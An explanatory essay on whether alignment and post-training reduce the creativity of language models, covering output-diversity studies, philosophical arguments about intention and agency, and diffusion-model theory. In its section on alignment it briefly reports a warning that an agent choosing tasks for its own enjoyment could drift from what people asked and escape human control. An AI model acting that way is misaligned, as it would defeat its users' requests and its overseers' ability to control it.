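# What creativity means for generative models, and whether alignment reduces it

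## The claim that alignment makes models less creative, and the terms it uses

Generative models are computer systems trained on many examples to produce text, images or other material. The most widely used are language models, which answer questions, write programs and compose stories. Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, give accurate answers and avoid harm. Researchers call this alignment, and since at least 2023 they have disagreed about whether it makes models less creative.

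West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, conclude that common alignment recipes weaken a range of abilities that models had before alignment. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, find that models trained on human preferences produce more usable variety than models without that training. The conflict comes mostly from different meanings of "alignment" and "creative". The choice of model explains little of it, since both groups tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

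### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in that text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the main phase of this training used 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the data and the intermediate versions. The result of this training is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since web pages contain both.

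To get text out, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides the model's raw score z for each token by T before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities are 94% and 6%, and at 2 they are 67% and 33%. Many programs also exclude the least likely tokens. With "top-p" set to 0.9, they draw only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

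These settings differ from study to study. West and Potts drew from the full list at temperature 1.0 in their experiments with games. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used 1.0 with top-p at 0.9. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0. A lower temperature narrows any model's output, so measurements of variety from different papers are not directly comparable. A high temperature raises the odds of every unlikely token, whether apt or senseless, so it does not simply undo the effects of training. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which it failed to recover variety lost in training.

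Everything developers do to a base model after this first stage is called post-training. The classic method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers through the same kind of training it had received on web text. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score, shifted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

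The ranking and the reinforcement learning together make up preference tuning. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on ranked answers without a separate reward model. Preference tuning had a large effect on InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues point out that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers. If the task is writing poems, the procedure fits the model to that group's taste in poems.

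Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The reward depends on a test, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs correctly, rather than on anyone's taste. The imitation stage has also changed. InstructGPT was trained on answers that people wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers generated by two other AI models.

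### What the word "alignment" covers

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) defines an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. This definition is broad enough to include teaching a model to answer a question instead of continuing the text, since that makes the model helpful. Training a model to decline dangerous requests is a much smaller part of alignment, and training it to solve equations has a different purpose.

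Studies of creativity seldom distinguish between these. West and Potts use "alignment" for four training recipes, from imitation alone to Meta's complete post-training of Llama 3.1, and Fortier and colleagues count reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a stage of alignment. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of machine-written fiction, observes that work on creative generation typically compares a base model with a single finished one. If the finished model writes duller stories, this comparison cannot show whether the cause was the question-and-answer format, the examples it imitated, the contractors' taste, the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or the safety training.

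Developers can separate safety training from other training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two models with the same architecture, initial training data and post-training, except that one learned to refuse unsafe requests and the other learned to give as much help as it safely could. Adding a third model with no safety training and giving all three creative tasks would test directly whether safety training makes models less creative. Comparing a base model with a commercial assistant is a much weaker test, because the assistant has also had other post-training.

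### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition, which says that creativity requires originality and effectiveness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger discussed it in a 2012 paper of that name. Other writers use "novelty" instead of originality, and "value", "usefulness" or "fit" instead of effectiveness. The value requirement excludes junk such as a random string of letters, which is new, and Kant had already remarked that there can be original nonsense.

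Some philosophers reject this value condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) reports an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, in which an elaborate torture device kills its victims too quickly to be good even as a torture device, but its design may still be creative. Berys Gaut takes a middle position, on which a creative thing need only be good of its kind. The condition is hard to give up for language models, because a base model at a high temperature will produce new nonsense indefinitely. The condition also requires someone to judge value. Langkau, in *Theories of Creativity*, quotes the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu's view that people or communities evaluate a thing as new and significant at a given time. Crowd workers, literary critics and an automatic scoring model can each rate the same poem differently.

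The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise, writing in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that creative ideas are "new, surprising, and valuable". She describes three kinds of surprise. An idea may be merely improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed. Or it may have seemed impossible until someone changed the rules of the style, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. Improbability is easy to measure in a language model because the model assigns a probability to every token. The other two kinds depend on what people know about a style, which token probabilities don't capture.

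Boden also separates two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, in *Macbeth*, but the girl has still been creative because she has never read the play. A language model trained on much of the web almost certainly has *Macbeth* in its training data, so it may produce the same line from memory. For a model, the nearest equivalent of "new to the person who has it" is "absent from the training data", and outsiders can check that only for models whose developers publish the data.

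Originality here means how much an output differs from what existed before. It is easy to confuse with variety, which is how much a model's outputs differ from each other. A model would show variety without originality if it recited a hundred different proverbs from a book, and originality without variety if it gave the same new proof a hundred times. Much of the evidence about alignment and creativity concerns variety.

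All of this treats creativity as a property of the thing made, which is the product view. The process view looks instead at how the thing came about. Langkau argues for treating these as separate questions, just as philosophers ask what empathy is without first settling which of the resulting acts are good. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) report in *Creativity Reconsidered* that theorists who put the process first have proposed imagination, emotion, curiosity and, most often, conscious intention as requirements. Anyone who accepts the intention requirement and thinks that language models have no intentions must conclude that base models were never creative, and so alignment could not have made them less creative.

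### Four choices inside one claim

Anyone who claims that alignment makes models less creative is choosing a concept of creativity, a measure of it, a comparison between models, and a cause for the difference. Studies that differ on any of these can still report the same conclusion in the same words.

Even when the concept is settled, the result can depend on the measure. A common way to measure variety is to sample many answers to one prompt, convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between pairs. Another is to count distinct word sequences. Karouzos and colleagues applied both to stories from Olmo 3. Between the base model and the finished reasoning model, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only the wording would conclude that post-training had made the stories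 more varied.

A loss of capability caused by alignment is often called an alignment tax. Askell and colleagues describe the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. They tested a very light form of alignment, a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and found that it made small models worse at writing Python code and large ones better. They warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference tuning lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training recovered much of the loss.

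Later papers put the tax into formulas, and the formulas start from different places. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score of the safety-trained model from the score of the pretrained model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) takes as its starting point a reasoning model immediately before safety training, so that earlier post-training does not count. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) fixes a level of safety first and measures the capability lost in reaching it. The starting point matters just as much for creativity. If C is any score for creativity, the total change across a three-stage recipe is a sum:

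$$C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{final}} = (C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{imitation}}) + (C_{\text{imitation}} - C_{\text{preference}}) + (C_{\text{preference}} - C_{\text{final}})$$

Different training stages can have opposite effects on creativity. Comparing a model only before and after all the stages measures their total effect. Developers can also mix safety examples into any stage, so even measuring each stage separately does not isolate the effect of safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that the evidence on alignment taxes comes from studies that measure different things, and advises against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

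Fortier and colleagues argue that the sameness seen after post-training is already latent in the base model. They trained the base version of a small Llama 3.1 model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. They then asked for a hundred metaphors about time, and 48% of the answers compared it to a river, although none of the training examples had mentioned one. The sandwich comparison took hold only after they had repeated it five to seven times. When they instead added a single example of a comparison the model already favoured, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The experiment covers five topics and one small model, and it does not rule out post-training as a cause, since a preference strengthened this much affects users differently from a faint one. It does suggest that where a habit began and what made it dominant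 are separate questions.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) calls its capabilities and its propensities. Boden defines creativity as an ability, and so does the standard definition in psychology, as Langkau words it. But an experiment records what a model did with a certain prompt at a certain temperature, which is primarily evidence of a tendency.

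Karouzos and colleagues gave their models school-level arithmetic word problems and sampled sixteen answers to each. The base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the finished reasoning model in 93%. Yet every model, including the base model, found the right answer at least once in sixteen attempts for 94% to 97% of the problems. Post-training had therefore made the model far more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

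A loss of creativity could likewise mean that an ability has been suppressed or removed. An ability is suppressed if the trained model still has it but seldom shows it, and removed if no prompt or sampling method brings it back. The difference matters to users because they can get around suppression with a better prompt, but would need a different model if the ability were gone. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives an example of suppression. When asked directly for a kind of solution that did not work through cause and effect, three models supplied it in 80% to 87% of trials. There were only ninety trials in all, and they were exploratory, but they are enough to show that the models can produce such solutions. Failures are harder to interpret, because a different prompt might still work.

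## Does creating require intention? The spilled-paint example and language models

If creativity requires intention and language models have none, the experiments that report a loss of creativity have measured the loss of something else. The case for requiring intention rests largely on a few examples and an argument about praise.

### Spilled paint, trees and oysters

The best-known example comes from Berys Gaut. You walk through a studio and accidentally knock over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. Gaut's verdict, which Pearson and colleagues quote, is that you would not be creative, because the painting was "purely the product of luck". The argument from there to the intention requirement has five steps:

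1. The painting is original and valuable.
2. You were not creative in producing it.
3. So producing something original and valuable is not enough for being creative.
4. What you lacked was an intention to make the painting.
5. So being creative requires intention.

The argument is weak where it blames your lack of credit on a lack of intention. When you spilled the paint, you also used no skill or judgement, and you could not have done it again. Any of these would explain why you get no credit. Helliwell (2026) observes in *Can AI Create with Flair?* that Gaut's own remedy for such cases requires only that the maker have "a relevant purpose" and doesn't mention intention.

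The verdict in the spilled-paint example is also about you, not the canvas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "creative" can describe a person, a process or a product, so someone could deny that you were creative and still admire the picture as much as any other. Experiments on alignment nearly always score the text a model produces. Even if the spilled-paint argument is sound, those scores would stay the same, but they would measure the creativity of the text rather than that of the model.

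Brainard's *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* quotes other examples from Gaut: an oyster that produces a beautiful new pearl, a tree that grows an elegant and distinctive canopy, and tectonic movements that form unique diamonds. Gaut thinks none of these is creative. Luck can't be the reason, since oysters make pearls and trees grow canopies by regular processes. Gaut's explanation for the tree is that it "lacks desires, beliefs and other intentional states".

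A language model is more like the tree than the spilled paint. Its developers have adjusted it until it reliably produces passable poems, so a good one is not an accident. The case against calling models creative therefore rests mainly on the tree and the oyster, and people agree much less about these than about the paint. The philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner, for instance, argue that evolution is creative although it has no goals or understanding. Gaut's natural examples also lack more than intention, since one pearl is much like the next and the oyster does not throw away the bad ones.

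### Praise and responsibility

Paul and Stokes give a second argument in *Attributing Creativity*, one that doesn't depend on how people react to the oyster example. They note that "creative" is a word of praise. Praise is appropriate only when someone is responsible for what happened, and only an agent, someone who acts on purpose, can be responsible. So only agents can be creative.

Paul and Stokes also argue from how people defend their judgements of creativity. Suppose Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative, and Phil asks her why. She might mention what is new about the picture, but she is more likely to describe how Pollock laid the canvas on the floor, walked about on it, and dripped and threw the paint. The example suggests that people care how a work came about. It gives weaker support to the claim that creating requires intention, because Pollock said that he painted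 in a kind of trance, and he left handprints and cigarette butts in the paint without noticing.

Paul and Stokes's own survey of the field shows the gap between "the process matters" and "intention matters". Two of the six proposals they list for the right kind of process point away from intention. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Dean Simonton require some blind variation, and the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner requires partial independence from intentional control. Paul and Stokes favour agency, but they call this emphasis a placeholder "of sorts" and say that none of their arguments is conclusive on its own.

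Creativity and praise are also less closely linked than they seem. The torture device in Hills and Bird's example may be creative, but few people would praise its designer. Pearson and colleagues suggest that calling something creative expresses approval, which becomes praise when the thing is a person. Approving of a model's ability to produce new and valuable things does not imply that the model deserves anything. A different reply is that creative achievements can be praiseworthy even when they are effortless and outside voluntary control, a view that Langland-Hassan's *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* attributes to the philosopher Kauppinen. Kauppinen's *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* argues against the usual account of credit, which requires that an achievement be difficult and that competence, not luck, explain its success. Even without the difficulty requirement,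 the spilled paint would earn no credit, because no competence produced it.

### The case against creative models

In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (2021), Stokes and Paul discuss programs that generate images. They compare these programs with snowflakes and wind-blown dunes, which are new and beautiful although water and wind are not agents. They conclude that it isn't clear that the programs are creative, because it isn't clear that they are agents.

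Mark Runco goes further and calls what AI systems do "pseudo-creativity". The standard definition of creativity, which Runco helped to set out, does not mention intention, so this verdict needs an extra condition, which Runco supplies by saying that "it makes no sense to believe that machines have intentions". Runco's phrase "ostensible creativity of AI", in *Theoretical Overlap and Pragmatic Discrepancies Among Philosophy, Psychology, and Engineering*, reflects the same position.

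An older objection is that computers only follow rules. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Langland-Hassan answers that nobody gives a neural network a list of rules for its outputs. Training adjusts its connections until the outputs fit, and even its developers may be unable to state the resulting "rule". Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that following rules is compatible with creativity, since some traditional art is rule-bound, but still objects that rule-bound work is creative only where an agent does it. On this view, generative AI follows rules for modelling some functions of agency, which does not make it an agent.

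Brainard gives the fullest version of this argument. Brainard accepts that models make new things and that these may well have value, but argues that showing their products are no accident does not show that the models are agents. A houseplant, for example, grows towards a window neither by accident nor intentionally.

To explain what agency would add, Brainard uses the philosopher Gary Watson's idea that an action belongs to an agent in the relevant sense when it shows what the agent stands for. In May 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and received fourteen lines in praise of it. Nobody should conclude from this that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. That is fair, but a copywriter who dislikes cheese could write the same sonnet for an advertisement, and it could still be creative. If the standard excludes the copywriter, it is too strict. If the copywriter meets it because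 the sonnet shows a commitment to good work, anyone who still excludes the model needs a reason to think nothing comparable is true of it.

### Curiosity

Brainard also proposes that creating requires curiosity, which earlier accounts had not made central. The argument begins with what Gaut calls the ignorance principle. People who create something cannot know in advance both exactly what they are aiming at and exactly how to get there, or they would just be carrying out a plan. Creating therefore involves finding something out. Brainard reasons that since creating is also an exercise of agency, that agency should be directed at finding out, and curiosity is the motivation to gain knowledge or understanding.

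Two carpenters illustrate this. One picks an ornate dollhouse from a guidebook, follows every step and has no interest in learning anything. The other starts with a vague idea, improvises, and wants to see what she can make. Only the second is creative. But the carpenters differ in both planning and curiosity, so the example doesn't show which matters. A fairer test would be a bored carpenter who improvises a splendid dollhouse because a customer is paying for it. Many people would call that carpenter creative, and if they are right, the lack of a fixed plan matters rather than curiosity.

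Brainard argues that models have no curiosity because they pursue nothing unless somebody tells them to. Part of the evidence is that ChatGPT, when offered a chance to express a preference, answered that it had none. This is weak evidence because post-training shapes how chatbots answer such questions. Langland-Hassan notes that companies build guardrails into consumer products to discourage users from thinking the products are conscious, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, asked the same sort of question, stated its aims. Brainard, who limits the argument to models available in the summer of 2023, also cites a report that GPT-4 could not keep track of its intermediate steps and revise them. That evidence is now out of date, since current systems routinely write out intermediate steps and check their work, but the point about motivation does not depend on it.

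### What a prompt does

Followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky instead locate the difference in how speech relates to its surroundings. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026) distinguishes productivity, the ability to form new structures from given elements, from creativity, the use of that ability in a way that is appropriate to the situation but not controlled by any stimulus. A person in a quiet room may start talking about her grandmother, or say nothing. Whatever she says, others can usually see its point, but nobody could have predicted it from the room.

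The idea goes back to Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words when something acted on it, but could never arrange them in different ways to reply suitably to whatever people said in its presence. Language models can now reply this way, so the account has to rest on the other half of the test, freedom from the stimulus. On this account, models fail that half completely, because they produce nothing until they receive an input and then always produce something. Their apparent appropriateness is a good fit between the machine's function and human purposes, which developers improve from one generation to the next.

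A prompt does two separate things, though, and the argument is stronger for one than for the other. It sets the model going, and it influences what comes out. For a prompt $z$ and an output of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, z)$$

The prompt appears in every factor, so it affects every token. It does not normally determine which token comes next, because the program draws at random from the probabilities. A model asked for a poem about time at a temperature of 1 could produce many different poems, and someone who knew the prompt could not predict any of them in detail. The person writing the prompt fully controls whether the model writes at all, and has more control over what it writes as the temperature falls.

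Defenders of the account would reply that random sampling is not freedom, and they are right that it does not make a model's output more purposeful. But it follows that the wide range of a base model's outputs was never creativity in this sense.

Langland-Hassan suggests that a model carrying out a user's wishes resembles an artist working for a patron, director or editor, who sets the task but leaves the work open. This comparison is more awkward for a Chomskyan, who has to answer that the artist could also have refused or painted something nobody asked for. That is a real difference from a chatbot. The contrast may also arise partly because observers can see a chatbot's whole input but cannot list everything acting on a painter. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* replies that an appeal to hidden complexity explains nothing until someone finds the causes, but concedes that science might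 one day explain ordinary speech. It is unclear how much of the contrast would remain if it did.

### Neither accident nor intention

Brainard's houseplant example shows that something can be neither accidental nor intentional. Langland-Hassan also relies on this possibility but reaches the opposite conclusion from Brainard's. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, even if you had no particular harmony in mind. Training similarly tunes a neural network's millions of parameters, and experience and genes have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. Young's songs and the network's outputs can express that tuning without anyone having intended them.

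Support for this comes largely from artists. Young says he stops as soon as he starts thinking, and Paul Simon consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. Such remarks count against the idea that a creator forms a plan and then carries it out. They count less against a modest intention requirement, because even if Young's songs are unplanned, he still sits down to write one, notices when the ideas have stopped, and quits.

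Gaut's own account is closer to this modest version. Gaut says that being creative takes "flair", a term meant to exclude four kinds of making: making by accident, mechanical search (such as trying every available combination of materials), following exact rules (as in painting by numbers), and working without evaluation, like a chimpanzee that goes on adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away. On this account, creativity therefore requires a purpose, some understanding or skill, judgement in applying rules, and an ability to evaluate the work.

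Gaut, relying on the philosopher John Searle, thought that computers would fail the requirement of understanding. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese uses an instruction book to give sensible replies to Chinese messages, and Searle concludes that running a program is not understanding. Helliwell avoids the dispute by noting that Gaut sometimes asks for understanding *or* skill. Gaut describes skills as accomplishments that not everyone has and that people can learn and practise. Helliwell argues that some AI systems have skills in this sense, and that skill does not require understanding, since great athletes are often poor coaches because they cannot explain what they do.

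The evaluation condition is harder to meet than Helliwell allows. Helliwell's main example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second scores how well they pass as images from the training set. The scores then change the first network. This is evaluation, but it happens during training, so it is little evidence of whether the finished generator judges its own work. Similarly, Gaut's chimpanzee could have had an excellent critic earlier and still not know when to stop.

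This debate rests on a disagreement about what agency requires. The abstract of Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, argues that the reasons for requiring agency call only for a minimal kind, in which a system counts as an agent if its behaviour is directed at goals, even if it has no mental states. Opponents reply that real agency takes conscious intention. The philosopher Tom McClelland, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, calls the result a "dialectical stalemate", since defenders of artificial creativity can deny that agency requires consciousness without weakening their position. The stalemate would be hard to break by finding out whether models are conscious. McClelland is agnostic about whether AI could ever be conscious, according to an interview by Thought Economics.

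### Creative ability and its signs

Pearson and colleagues try to avoid the stalemate by treating intention as evidence. They accept much of the tuning view but find it incomplete. They object that a single output that expresses a system's tuning could still be a fluke or the first of a long series of near-copies. They also think the view dismisses the link between creativity and praise too quickly.

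The objection about flukes conflates two questions, because tuning can be present even when a judge cannot recognise it from one output. The objection about near-copies is much stronger, because a music box is perfectly tuned and plays nothing by accident, yet it is not creative.

Their own proposal is that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, in a way directed at a goal and not merely at random. When people call someone creative, they infer that the person is organised so as to be able to do this again. Several signs support the inference, and none of them is necessary:

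- repeated performance
- controlled unpredictability, between following rules and pure chance
- intentions stated beforehand, and an explanation afterwards
- knowledge that someone designed the system for the purpose
- changes of approach when an obstacle appears

A black box that kept producing masterpieces would count as creative on that evidence alone. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but she planned *Wuthering Heights*, worked on it for a long time and overcame obstacles, so we can reasonably think she could have written another. The spilled paint doesn't count as creative because you could not repeat the result.

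The oyster is a harder test because it produces pearls repeatedly and not at random, and each pearl is new in the sense that it did not exist before. Pearson and colleagues are willing to call nature creative in a weaker sense, so they could accept that the oyster is creative too. Gaut would reply that this gives up the concept people care about. To exclude the oyster, Pearson and colleagues would have to require more novelty than one pearl has over another, but they don't specify how much, or how often an agent has to succeed.

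They also say that the same prompt hardly ever gives the same output twice because users' input continually changes the weights of many generative systems. This does not describe the usual language model, whose weights stay fixed after release and whose answers differ because of random sampling. A user can remove most of these differences by setting the temperature close to zero. Unpredictability, one of the signs of creative ability, is therefore partly under the control of whoever runs the program.

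A model's after-the-fact explanation of its work is also an uncertain sign of intention. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, it listed artistic decisions that included an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB.

The proposal rests on the claim that people increasingly call AI creative, so a theory that rules this out no longer matches how people use the word. Pearson and colleagues support this by counting four phrases, "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer", in Google's collection of digitised books and in a large collection of online news. Use of "creative AI" rises steeply in the books from about 2017, and both collections show a recent increase. The counts stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

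Counts of the phrase "creative AI" show very little. As Pearson and colleagues acknowledge, a sentence that denies the possibility of creative AI adds to the total just as one that affirms it does. The news figures are absolute numbers, so they would rise with any growth in writing about AI. The phrase may also often mean AI for creative work. Brainard describes this ambiguity in another context: people call a paintbrush a creative tool because painters use it. Comparing "creative AI" with "creative software" would therefore have helped more than comparing it with "creative engineer". Pearson and colleagues also report a 2022 survey study by Caterina Moruzzi, which found that people's judgements of a system's agency and of its creativity tend to rise and fall together. We would expect this whether people treat agency as evidence of creativity or as a requirement for it.

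### What changes when the model is an agent

Most of these arguments are about chatbots or image generators. In engineering, an AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search or a piece of code, the program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) ask what this loop adds. They separate "functionalist" creativity, which anyone can judge from the product, from "ontological" creativity, which depends on the process, the person and the social setting. These are close to the product and process views.

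They find that agents already produce new, surprising and valuable things, and so have some functionalist creativity. The loop also improves agents on the ontological side. An agent can evaluate and revise a draft before returning anything, which is what Gaut required of the chimpanzee, and it can react to its environment, including the work of other agents.

Agents still fall short in three ways. First, they have no interest of their own in a task. Reinforcement learning can include a bonus for exploring unfamiliar options, which researchers sometimes call curiosity, but someone else has chosen that incentive. Second, agents don't learn continually. A memory file can store what happened yesterday, but the file goes into the prompt of an unchanged model. Third, Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents lack intentions and personality. An agent may choose its next action, but it cannot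 decline to respond, because even a refusal is an output that the program requires.

The Chomskyan reply to agents is similarly that running a model in a loop moves the human prompt further back but doesn't remove it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents posted more than 120,000 times within days and discussed forming a union and founding a religion. But their owners had registered them and given them subjects, and a timer prompted them at intervals to take part.

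### What follows for alignment

These accounts are about whether a model can be creative at all. Their consequences for alignment are inferences.

If creating requires intention and models have none, then models have no creativity for alignment to reduce. The experimental results still stand, but they have to be described differently. The small Llama model that Fortier and colleagues trained kept comparing time to a river, and on this view its output lacked variety, or usefulness to someone who wants a fresh metaphor. That loss may matter just as much as a loss of creativity would. It may even make the person using the model less creative, as a painter can do less with fewer colours.

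The Chomskyan account supports the same conclusion. A base model's greater range gives it no advantage, because a random draw is not freedom. Training a model to respond more suitably to prompts improves its productivity.

Other accounts of creativity require curiosity or an interest in the task for its own sake. Models do not yet have these motives, so alignment cannot have removed them, but it might prevent them from developing. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that an agent that chose tasks for its own enjoyment could drift far from what people had asked for and might escape human control. Developers work against that outcome when they train models to stick to the user's request. If creativity requires such curiosity, alignment does conflict with creativity, but the conflict lies in the future and cannot be measured by comparing present models.

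On the minimal view of agency, alignment could make a model more creative. A base model continues a sermon as readily as a shopping list and pursues no particular goal from one text to the next. Post-training rewards it for the same kinds of result across many situations, and if this gives it steadier goals, it becomes more like an agent. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and critics would add that the goals are still the developers'. Langland-Hassan suspects that current AI lacks an individual perspective, more than it lacks consciousness, because its training data are so indiscriminate. Post-training can make a model more of an individual by giving it a recognisable voice, but it also makes the model's outputs more alike, because every user hears that same voice.

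The ability account gives no single answer on whether post-training reduces creativity, because both rigid repetition and mere randomness count against a model. Post-training seems to strengthen several of the signs that Pearson and colleagues list. For example, they note that a model can change course when told that its story is uncreative, and models learn to follow such instructions mostly in post-training. Post-training also makes a model more likely to state a plan and explain its choices, though the mistaken rhyme scheme shows that a fluent explanation may be weak evidence. Unpredictability is the sign most at risk, because a model becomes more like the music box if post-training concentrates its outputs on a few responses.

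It also matters whether the model or the reader does the selecting. A reader who samples a hundred poems from a base model and keeps the best one may get an original and valuable poem, but the ability to produce such a poem reliably belongs to the model and the reader together. Preference tuning builds some of that selection into the model. This could make the model more capable on its own while giving the reader less to choose from. Researchers could find the gain by scoring single answers, but they would need to compare many answers to find the loss.

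## Image generators: how a trained model makes pictures it was never shown

Almost every account of creativity requires a creator to make something new. A common objection is that trained models cannot do even this, because they only copy or blend their training data. Small image generators allow the most precise test of this objection, because researchers can now calculate much of their output before running them.

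### The blurry photocopy

The best-known version of the objection is about text. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023), a science fiction writer, thinks a language model resembles a copy of the web made with lossy compression, which keeps an approximation of the original and discards the rest. His first example is a photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13 because the photocopier had saved space by storing one image for several regions that looked alike. Chiang thinks a language model paraphrases the web instead of quoting it, and that readers mistake the paraphrase for understanding. He compares ChatGPT's description of losing a sock in the dryer, written in the style of the Declaration of Independence, to image software filling in a missing pixel by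 averaging its neighbours.

Langland-Hassan replies that a language model contains no saved texts to cut and paste, only statistical relationships between words. He adds that GPT-4 could suggest why an employee in an invented scene was avoiding a task, and that it scored in the 88th percentile on the American law school admission test, neither of which a blurred summary of existing pages could do.

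The test results are better evidence than the point about storage, because a network can reproduce a work even if its weights contain no file of it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) note in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that researchers have found trained image generators reproducing pictures from their training data.

Chiang also says the analogy would stop applying once models produced text good enough to train new models on. Developers now routinely train models on such text, and Olmo 3 is one example. But this shows only that little was lost in the copying, and doesn't explain how a model could add anything.

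### From noise to a picture

Many image generators, including DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a picture, treat it as a list of pixel values, shrink the values and add random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture and $\eta$ is the noise. As $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0, the picture goes from clean to pure noise. Training adjusts the network to estimate the added noise from the noisy picture as accurately as it can. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove a little of the noise, and repeats.

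Each estimate amounts to a direction in which to change the pixels. At any noise level, some noisy pictures are more probable than others. The score function gives the change that would raise a picture's probability fastest:

$$s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

The best estimate of the noise is this score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-a_t}$, so learning to estimate noise is the same task as learning the score.

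Kamb and Ganguli explain why a network that learned the score perfectly would never make anything new. Every noisy picture in training came from one of a finite number of training pictures $y_i$, which gives an exact formula for the ideal score:

$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_i w_i(x)\,\bigl(\sqrt{a_t}\,y_i - x\bigr), \qquad w_i(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\sqrt{a_t}\,y_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

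Each training picture pulls the noisy picture towards itself. How hard it pulls depends on its weight $w_i$, the probability that the noisy picture came from that training picture. As the noisy picture moves closer to one training picture, that picture's weight rises and it pulls harder.

Suppose the training set consists of two pictures of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (+1). A noisy pixel with a value of 0.2 is slightly nearer to white. That value gives white a weight of 54% early in the process, when $a_t$ is 0.1, and 98% near the end, when $a_t$ is 0.9. In a full-sized picture, the weights concentrate on one training picture much sooner, and the program ends up with an exact copy of it. So if a diffusion model produces anything original, it has not learned exactly what it was trained to compute.

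### Two limits that produce a mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the cause of this failure in the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. This design gives the networks locality, meaning that the change to a pixel depends only on a patch of pixels around it. It also gives them translational equivariance, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

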